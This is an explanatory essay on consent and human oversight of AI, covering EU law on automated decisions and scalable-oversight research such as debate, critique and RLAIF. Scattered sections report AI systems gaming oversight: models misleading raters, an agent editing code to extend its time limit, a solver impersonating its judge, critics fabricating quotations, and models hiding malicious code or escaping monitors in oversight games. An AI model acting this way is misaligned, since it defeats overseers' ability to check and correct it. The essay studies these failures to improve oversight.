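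The EU's AI Act only partly addresses this problem. Its ban on manipulation has applied since 2 February 2025 (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). The ban, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, covers systems with either the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, but only if the technique is subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". A developer could argue that a tendency its model picked up in training was not purposeful. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban are not binding, so the courts may have to decide.

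Methods for detecting deliberate deception may also work poorly on models that were not deliberately trained to deceive. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small detector that reads a model's activations, on the RLHF-trained programming model, and it did little better than chance. A similar probe had been almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them. One possible reason for the difference is that the RLHF-trained model's activations contain no information that its program is wrong, so the probe has nothing to detect.

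### Rewarding something other than approval

Developers could reward correct answers instead of approved ones. When Wen and colleagues did this, the models got more answers right, and people's false acceptances rose much less than under the original training. The reading-comprehension model's arguments were often unconvincing, so evaluators reasonably tended to mark themselves unsure.

This works only where somebody can establish the right answer, and a partial check can fail in the same way as a human rater. The original programming model was trained on two simple tests, not directly on human approval, and it learned to write wrong programs that passed simple tests. The programmer's company could reward an agent when payroll still runs after a deletion, but the agent would get the same reward if it had deleted files that payroll doesn't use.

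Where approval is the only signal available, a developer can at least measure how often the raters are wrong. If raters approve a share t of good proposals and a share f of bad ones, and their overall approval rate is a, then the share of proposals that are good is

g = (a − f) / (t − f).

In the example at the start of this section, the programmer's approval rate rose to 74%. A developer who still assumed that she accepted 30% of bad proposals would calculate that 73% of the agent's proposals were good. Using her new rate of 50% gives 60%, the same as before the change. The developer therefore has to measure this rate, f, again after each round of training, using errors that the newly trained model makes, because an older model's mistakes may be easier to spot. OpenAI drew a related lesson from its failed update and promised to test for sycophancy before each release, and to block a launch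 over it even when user trials look good.

Regulators have mostly chosen to ban particular designs. The GDPR prohibits pre-ticked boxes, and *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) notes that the EU's Digital Services Act explicitly restricts dark patterns. Regulators can enforce such bans without proving what the designer intended, and software can check many websites for a missing button. Similar rules would suit the programmer's approval screen. "Deny" should be as easy to find as "allow", and the tool should not preselect "always allow".

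An agent's text is harder to regulate this way because it can persuade in a different way each time. The nearest equivalent in training is a penalty for a named behaviour. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the folder example, subtracting 0.41 from the reward for agreeing would bring agreement back from 76% to 30%, but it would not remove the sycophancy that existed before training. The developer would also need a detector that recognises when an answer endorses a false belief, even if only by omission. If the detector misses some kinds of flattery, training against it can favour those kinds.

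## Whether the person can refuse

Making "deny" as easy to find as "allow" helps the programmer only if she can accept the consequences of refusing. Suppose the server will run out of space by evening, her manager expects the agent to deal with it, and nobody has given her another way to free up room. She may read the command, doubt it, and let it run anyway.

### Consent with no practicable alternative

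Companies usually offer their terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis. A parent whose child's school uses a messaging app will miss the school's messages if she rejects the app's terms, so she accepts the terms whatever they contain.

A bad alternative does not by itself make consent invalid. A patient with a burst appendix may die without surgery, but she can still validly consent to it, because the surgeon did not cause her illness and is offering to treat it. But if the surgeon refused to operate unless she also joined his drug trial, he would be using her need for the operation to get her agreement to something else, which is arguably the kind of control that Faden and Beauchamp's voluntariness condition rules out.

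The conditionality rule in Article 7 of the GDPR counts against consent when a company makes a service conditional on data use that the service does not need. A map app, for example, needs a user's location to give directions, but it does not need to pass it to advertisers. According to the GDPR's recitals, which explain its articles, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. It is also unlikely to be free when there is a clear imbalance of power, such as between a citizen and a public authority.

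Regulators and courts have since had to decide whether a fee counts as a detriment. In July 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Germany's competition authority and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, that users can give valid consent even to a dominant company, though the company's dominance counts against the consent being free. The court also said that the company must offer users who refuse the extra data use an equivalent service without it, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

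Meta relied on that phrase in November 2023, when it began asking European users either to consent to personalised advertising or to pay €9.99 a month on the web, and more on a phone. This is known as "consent or pay". In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, gave its opinion that large platforms would usually not get valid consent by offering only those two options. It wanted them to consider also offering a free version with advertising that uses less personal data.

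The board's opinion is not binding, but in April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The law requires these platforms to offer users who do not consent a less personalised but equivalent service. The fine covered the period up to November 2024, when Meta lowered its prices and added a free version with less personalised advertisements. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer EU users a revised choice between sharing all their data and sharing less.

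Newspapers use the same arrangement, and in August 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against *Der Standard* over a different part of it. Readers had to accept every use of their data or subscribe, and the court held that they should have been able to agree to some purposes and refuse others.

A fee also changes what a company can learn from an acceptance. Suppose a user would pay up to €4 a month to avoid tracking, but refusing costs €5.99 a month. She will accept, although she would rather not be tracked. If she could refuse for free, her acceptance would be better evidence of what she wants, provided she understood the difference between the two options. Fees also add up across sites. If ten sites each charged €5.99 a month, refusing all of them would cost her about €720 a year.

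If the programmer refuses, she loses time and her manager disapproves. Her company could give her something like the board's third option by letting the agent move the files to a holding folder for a month. She could then refuse the deletion without leaving the server full. A reversible command would also make a mistaken approval less harmful.

### When a score counts as the decision

Some decisions are made without the agreement of the person they affect. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. A controller that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her view and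 contest the decision.

The word "solely" makes the protection depend on whether a human reviewer takes part. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, point out that most AI systems in use probably fall outside the rule because a person has some role in the decision. A lender could therefore hire someone to click "confirm" and claim that Article 22 no longer applies. The EU's data protection regulators have said that the review must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

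In the SCHUFA case (2023), the Court of Justice looked at how much influence an automated score had in practice. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score, but it gave only general information and argued that the bank, not the agency, had made the decision. The German court hearing the case noted that a poor score almost always leads banks to refuse a consumer loan.

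The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the refusal fully, because SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing and the bank usually would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so people are protected even if they never invoke it. CK's later case against Dun & Bradstreet concerned what such a company has to explain.

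The judgment sets no threshold for how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement suggests that the bank does, but a careful loan officer would also agree with an accurate score most of the time, just as a careful programmer would approve most of a good agent's commands. A better test would be to give loan officers some deliberately wrong scores and see whether they reject them.

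The Digital Omnibus may alter Article 22 of the GDPR. The Commission proposed to recast the right as a list of conditions under which controllers may automate a decision, and to specify that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected that the proposal moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions and that the looser test of necessity would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

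An early compromise in the Council seemed to drop these changes, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed their removal. Part of the proposal then returned in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May. This draft restores the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its recital on Article 22 still states that a controller may automate a decision that a human could have taken. A bank could then argue more easily that its contracts require automated scoring. Applicants would keep the right to ask for human review afterwards, but their protection would depend more on the quality of that review. The Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a final text.

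### What the AI Act asks of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

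Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's advice. Psychologists distinguish between following wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Unlike approval fatigue, automation bias can affect even a rested, attentive reviewer. She may check the recommendation carefully and then decide that the machine is more likely to be right than she is.

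These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force six days earlier, moved that date to 2 December 2027, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, and confirms that assessing a person's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. A credit agency therefore has until December 2027 to comply with Article 14, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to its scores.

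Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A bank could give its loan officers training, written instructions and a button that overrides the score, and still not know whether they use the button when the score is wrong.

### How reviewers use the power to override

The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict fully automated decisions, and others require human discretion or meaningful human input. Green concluded that the policies assume, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence suggests they cannot.

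Some of that evidence comes from experiments that Green ran with Yiling Chen. They recruited people online to predict whether real criminal defendants would miss their court dates or be arrested again before trial. Some participants saw an algorithm's risk score, but they still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone, and they could not reliably judge its accuracy or their own. They also responded to the scores in ways that raised their risk estimates for black defendants and lowered them for white ones. The participants were not judges and nobody's freedom depended on their answers, so these effects may be larger or smaller in a courtroom.

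In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, about 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one designed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, but participants' own prejudices still affected their decisions. In interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the advice. Part of the problem may therefore be that nobody had told them what to look for.

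A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consult a risk assessment when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and made release without cash bail the default for those at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and even that increase faded as judges went back to their old habits.

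The judges had professional experience, clear authority to depart from the default, and reason to fear the publicity if someone they released committed a serious crime. The experimental participants had much less reason to prefer their own view. Automation bias is therefore not inevitable, but resisting a machine's advice is useful only if the advice is wrong. In Stevenson's data, judges followed the tool less over time, but they may have been correcting its mistakes or ignoring good advice.

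An example shows how demanding this is. Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 900 right, and a reviewer reverses 100 of them. If she picks them at random, she will correct about 10 wrong decisions and spoil about 90 right ones, so the number of right decisions falls to 820. She improves on the system only if more than half of her reversals fall on errors, although errors make up only a tenth of the decisions. If the system gets 99% right, she still has to be right about more than half of her reversals, but now only one decision in a hundred is wrong. (This treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly. If letting a bad deletion through costs far more than blocking a good one, more mistaken refusals are worth accepting.)

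A review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and others, described by Wilson and colleagues, fits this arithmetic. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them lowered performance on decisions but raised it on creative tasks. It also lowered performance where the AI was better than the person, and raised it where the AI was not.

Wilson and colleagues infer that better models may lead to worse outcomes. This goes further than the result they describe, which compares each pairing of a person and a system with whichever of the two does better alone. A reviewer may make an excellent system's decisions slightly worse and still get more right than a reviewer with a poor system. The result does suggest that a reviewer's power to override becomes harder to use well as the system improves.

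### Conditions for a refusal that works

Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh studied researchers who test AI agents in a computational biology laboratory. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, they argue that effective oversight requires people to know enough about the system, observe enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it, and intervene in time when it fails. A pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to stop it.

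An agent turns a goal into a plan and a plan into actions, and it can go wrong at either step. In the laboratory, agents sometimes appeared to complete a task but had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh also describe an earlier system, the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built to automate research. When its experiments ran past the researchers' time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. Someone who looked only at the finished results might never have learned of the attempt.

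For the programmer, knowledge would include the fact that her agent sometimes mistakes archived files for rubbish, and observation would mean seeing which folders it has searched. She has control if she can change the plan or limit the agent's permissions. She can intervene in time if the command waits for her answer, but if the agent has already deleted half the files when the warning appears, refusing can save only the rest.

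Susanne Gaube, Markus Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, look beyond the individual reviewer. They define oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce risk, and judge it by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. A reviewer who meets all four of Passi and Singh's conditions but prevents no harm would fail this test.

Gaube and colleagues also divide the work into layers. One person may correct single outputs as they appear, while developers watch for patterns over weeks and compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. In their example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report while others check whether the software is getting worse. The programmer might see nothing unusual in one deletion, but a colleague with a month of logs could notice that the agent keeps deleting files from the same department.

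*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) includes another list, by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. It requires that overseers understand the system, can act on their own judgement, have the power to intervene effectively, and intend to achieve the oversight's purpose. The last condition has no counterpart in consent, since a patient may refuse surgery for any reason. But it matters for the bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who could have overridden a discriminatory recommendation and cared more about their employer's interests.

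How much a person can do also depends on what input the system takes from her. Chiodo and colleagues use the mathematics of computation to distinguish three arrangements. In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. In "endpoint action", she takes the last step after the machine has done its work. In "involved interaction", she answers questions along the way, and her answers affect what the machine does next. A route planner that offers a driver one route to accept or reject is trivial monitoring. If it offers several routes and she picks one, that is endpoint action. If she helps choose the stops and the timing, that is involved interaction, and her choices shape the whole route.

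Chiodo and colleagues count a question as real only if different answers can lead to different results, not counting the option to stop. The programmer's choice between "allow" and "deny" fails this test, however many times the agent asks. If the agent asked which folders it must keep, her answer would change the outcome, and she could give it without assessing the whole command. Chiodo and colleagues think involved interaction has the most potential for safety. It also takes the most attention, and the agent still decides which questions to ask.

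### Where the blame goes

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having little control over it. The person protects the system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light on their control panel suggested that it was shut, because the light showed only whether the signal to close it had been sent.

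Approval makes it easy to shift blame to the person who gave it. On Faden and Beauchamp's account, someone who authorises an operation takes responsibility for what follows, which is fair if she understood the choice and could have refused. A log entry showing that the programmer clicked "allow" looks like the same kind of authorisation, but it does not record what she understood or what consequences she would have faced for refusing. Passi and Singh warn that companies make users responsible for overseeing agents without giving them the time or authority to do it. They quote OpenAI, which told users "you're always in control" when it announced ChatGPT's agent mode.

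Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested whether people feel less responsible when they have less choice. In their experiment, 274 people watched ten short videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each, the drone got into trouble and the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system had greyed out the actions it judged unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. It always left the right action available until the last video, in which every action led to a crash.

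People with one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did, and felt they knew less about the situation and had contributed less to the outcome. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly from one another. People with one action could reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. Rejecting it would not have saved the drone, and Faas and colleagues call this kind of option a pseudo-choice. The programmer faces a pseudo-choice whenever the only alternative to the agent's command is a full server.

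Participants did not hold the developer more responsible when they felt less responsible themselves. The paper's abstract also reports no change in how responsible they held the AI system, although the paper's results show a difference between the groups with one and six actions. If overseers in real workplaces react the same way, an organisation could have a reviewer who does not feel answerable for a decision and nobody who feels more answerable in her place.

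Faas and colleagues find the result somewhat encouraging, because designers could remove dangerous options without making overseers feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. But accuracy improved only in the group with one action. Cutting the options from six to two preserved people's sense of responsibility without measurably improving safety. The participants were also novices, and no real drone could crash. The study measured how responsible they felt, which may differ from how responsible they were, since an operator can feel guilty about, and be blamed for, an accident she could not have prevented.

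Giving overseers more influence does not settle who is to blame. Chiodo and colleagues argue that a process with many real questions is easier to explain, because each one reveals something about what the machine is doing. However, such a process also makes it harder to tell whether the person or the machine caused the result. If the programmer named two folders to keep and the agent deleted a third that payroll needed, she contributed to the mistake, but so did whoever designed an agent that did not ask about the third.

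### The case for imperfect review

A reviewer who misses most errors may still be worth having, because the chance that she will catch some can deter a company from cutting corners. If a lender would save €100,000 by using an untested score and a reviewer has a one-in-ten chance of exposing it, a penalty of more than €1 million makes the expected penalty larger than the saving. The threat of a penalty works on people and firms that expect to pay it, but it does not work on an AI agent unless its developer uses what reviewers find to change the agent.

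Review also leaves a record. The programmer's log shows which command ran, when, and what the screen showed her, so her company can investigate if payroll fails. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations secure access to such records and let independent reviewers examine them after an incident. Gaube and colleagues' slower layers of oversight also need these records to find patterns that can't be seen in a single case.

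The strongest reason is that people can appeal. Someone who contests a decision knows facts about herself that the system may lack, and she has a motive to look for the mistake. Her complaint also shows the reviewer where to look. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 applicants a lender refuses were refused wrongly, and half of those 20 appeal, along with one in twenty of the rest. The reviewer gets 59 appeals, of which 10, or about one in six, involve a real mistake, compared with one in fifty of all refusals. The reviewer therefore has more reason to read each case carefully, and more information to work with. The other 10 people who were wrongly refused never complain, perhaps because they don't know that the lender was wrong.

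Green objects that the promise of human review can help a flawed system get adopted. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, he argues that oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability" for the harm their algorithms cause. He would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works. Under that rule, a lender could still offer appeals, but it could not use them to justify a score that had failed its tests.

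An appeal also helps only if the person knows the decision affected her and someone can reverse it. A bank can grant a loan it wrongly refused. But if the programmer's agent deletes customers' records, the customers may never find out, and without a backup, a successful complaint would not bring the records back.

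## Using other AI systems to help the judge

To catch a bad deletion beforehand rather than investigate it afterwards, the programmer could use a second AI system to check her agent's command. If the second system flags a problem, she has to decide which system to trust, when both may draw on more knowledge than she has.

### Choosing between two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson who can't judge a question herself can reasonably trust one expert over a rival. Philosophers call this the novice/expert problem. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of each expert by qualified people (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their past record.

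A novice has trouble using experts' arguments because many of the steps are "esoteric", meaning that she cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. If she can check the steps and see that they support the conclusion, she has a direct reason to believe it. Otherwise she can only judge how well each expert argues. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, she may infer that the first knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification, and warns that a polished speaker can seem better informed than he is.

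He thinks a past record may be the best evidence, because a claim that only experts can assess now may be easy for others to check later. Few people can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will know.

Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices can't use these criteria well enough to settle a real dispute. A well-prepared debater will seem more convincing than a genuine expert who lacks the same skill, and it takes expertise to tell whether experts who agree reached their views independently. Levy thinks people can use the criteria only to extend their trust from existing sources to new ones, which doesn't help someone who began with bad sources.

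AI researchers have deliberately built a situation much like Goldman's problem, though the comparison is an inference. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a less capable judge. The copies have the same credentials, record and stake in winning, so the judge has only their arguments to go on. The design partly answers Levy, because the debaters are equally skilled. It also gives each a reason to show the judge something she can check.

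### Critique, consultancy and debate

Critique is the simplest of the three main protocols. One model gives an answer, a second reads the question and the answer and points out faults, and the judge reads everything and decides. Rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejects the answer encourages it to look for real faults, but also to invent them. A critic of the programmer's agent might report that the payroll program reads a file in the folder marked for deletion, and she could check this by opening the program.

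In consultancy, a single model argues for a single answer, and the judge can usually question it before deciding. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate, and they often have the consultant argue for the wrong answer in half the cases. The judge's own questions are the only part of the setup that favours the truth. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position. The programmer is also in this position when she asks her agent whether its command is safe.

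In debate, two equally capable models defend opposing answers over several rounds, each reading what the other wrote in earlier rounds, and then the judge chooses an answer. If a developer uses the verdict for training, one debater gains what the other loses. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If one debater tells the programmer that nothing uses the folder, the other can win by showing her the line of code that does, which gives her a direct reason to believe the folder is in use. But the debater who persuades the judge gets the reward, so the method favours the truth only if the truth is easier to defend to that particular judge.

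### The first experiments

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran question-answering experiments with a design called sandwiching, in which people without expert knowledge use a model's help to try to match experts' answers. Researchers can then compare the two sets of answers to measure how well the oversight works.

Many early debate experiments used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. The debaters could read the passage but the judge could not. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward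 Hacking in RLAIF* that debate worked with strong human debaters but not with GPT-4.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges answer questions about passages the judges could not see. The judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. This supports Irving's hope, because greater skill on both sides apparently helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

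Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can also read the passage. A debater who knows the passage can quote the sentence that settles the question, so some of the early gains may have come from debaters finding evidence for the judge. In 2024, Zachary Kenton, Noah Siegel and others extended the research to mathematics, coding, logic and tasks involving images, with weak models judging strong ones. Debate had a smaller lead over consultancy in their experiments. Where the debaters had no private information, it did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

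The programmer can usually open the files herself, so her position is closer to the later experiments, where debate helped less.

### People as judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, and recorded their beliefs before they heard any arguments. They then judged factual claims with help from GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Among people with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

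*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people each judged one case about a little-known scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false general belief about the subject. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

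Guessing would have scored 50%, so the debate group started below chance and finished only modestly above it. Part of the rise may be a recovery from an unusually low start. Carro and colleagues got a better result, 65.3% accuracy, by combining people's separate verdicts after a debate and giving more weight to confident people. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't help. A single programmer reviewing each command can't take a vote, but a company could have several people review its most dangerous commands.

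### When a critic helps a weaker model

Because companies can't have a person check every answer, much of the research uses a weaker model as the judge. Carro and colleagues got mixed results with such judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for such differences. In their version of debate, a stronger model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic from the same model agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They compare this with consultancy, in which the stronger model defends its own solution without a critic. Their scoring gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly. They also examined how often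 judges that reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in judge's score with debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
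| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise what the critic said rather than check it. Because both conditions were absent in the same two pairings, the five pairings cannot show which one matters more.

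The difference between the judges resembles Goldman's distinction. A judge who runs the critic's counterexample has a direct reason to reject the solution, while one who only notes that the critic disagrees is relying on the critic's word.

Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections stayed roughly level. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. In the successful pairing on code, a second consultant did not help the judge as much as the critic did, so the critic's independent check mattered more than the extra text.

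This is a reason to give the programmer a single specific objection rather than a long debate, which would also take more of her attention. But these problems have answers that a computer can verify, and a critic may have much less to point to when the question is whether a folder is still worth keeping.

### Training against a critic

A developer can also use the judge's verdicts as rewards, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). A model trained this way can learn to exploit its judge's mistakes, much as models can learn to mislead human raters.

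Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic prevents this. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

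In the other arrangement, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever reward the solver lost. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The judge and solver also stayed accurate for much longer, which matters more than the modest gain at the peak because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

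However, the critic did not become honest. Some critics were told to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack almost everything, because training rewarded only rejections. In early trials without a word limit, the critic won nearly every exchange by swaying the judge with long critiques. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer, and they think critics will exploit the judge unless developers impose some such limit. But the limit also stops a critic from properly explaining a subtle error.

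When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and used capital letters for emphasis. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge, although extra rounds had not helped the stronger one. This training could therefore realistically produce Levy's skilled debater, and a person who can't follow the mathematics might do no better than the weakened judge.

### How success falls as the gap grows

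Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the capability gap. They treat oversight as a game between a weaker "Guard" and a stronger "Houdini" that tries to get past it, and rate both sides with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Guard's score is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

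A Guard with the same score as the Houdini has an even chance of winning, and one 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. But these scores measure skill at one game, and that skill may rise faster or slower than a model's general ability. In debate, where the judge is the Guard, more capable judges did better on one set of questions, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about hiding malicious behaviour in code, more capable Houdinis won more often, mainly because more of their hidden code worked.

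When a system is far more capable than its judge, a developer might try to oversee it with a chain of models. A trusted model checks one slightly more capable than itself, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the target is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, skill rises point for point with general ability, and the game gives a Guard a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini. The formula then gives these results:

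| Steps in the chain | Chance that each succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Extra steps help at first because each overseer faces a smaller gap. Beyond four steps, the added chance that one of them fails outweighs the benefit of making each step easier. If the Guard had no built-in advantage, a single step would be best and would succeed only 1% of the time.

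Engels and colleagues fitted the model to four games and estimated the best achievable success rate at a gap of 400 points in general ability. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a game of finding a hidden killer among villagers, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape. The debate figure is much higher than the others, but only 1.7 points above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. Success rates fall further as the gap widens.

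These are rough estimates. The models were prompted to play villains, and the measure of general ability came from ratings by chatbot users. The debate setup also relied on the debaters opposing each other, while advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge. The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent, but one mistake could make the next more likely, because a deceptive model that is wrongly cleared goes on to check its successor. A chain of overseers extends trust in the way Levy describes, so it depends on the first model being trustworthy.

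### Judges that make the same mistakes

The programmer could also ask several AI systems and go with the majority. Goldman shows with probability theory why agreement may be worth nothing. Suppose reviewers X and Y both approve a command. Their joint approval multiplies the odds that the command is safe by

[P(X approves | safe) / P(X approves | dangerous)] × [P(Y approves | X approves, safe) / P(Y approves | X approves, dangerous)].

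If Y is just as likely to follow X when the command is dangerous as when it is safe, the second ratio equals one and Y's approval adds no evidence that the command is safe. This can happen even if Y doesn't copy X every time.

Suppose the programmer thinks a command is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and X approves 90% of safe commands and 30% of dangerous ones. X's approval raises the chance that the command is safe from 50% to 75%. Approval from an equally good reviewer whose errors were independent would raise it to 90%, but approval from a copy that always agrees with X would leave it at 75%. If Y reviews the commands X has approved, and approves 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the dangerous ones, Y's approval raises the chance only to 78%.

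In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The programmer's employer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because it can plant errors for both reviewers to find and measure how often Y catches the ones X misses.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar concern to AI agents that research the safety of their successors. In its example, an agent writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, counting them as independent evidence makes the model look much safer than it is. Agents may share weights, training data and a training process, and their human reviewers share biases of their own.

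Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, also doubt that splitting a hard question into easier ones will remove the need for judgement. For example, someone still has to decide how much they can infer about a more capable model from an experiment on a small test model, and experts may disagree. Splitting the question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole. But debate and similar methods then need a way to combine uncertain answers whose errors are related, and the researchers think these methods lack one.

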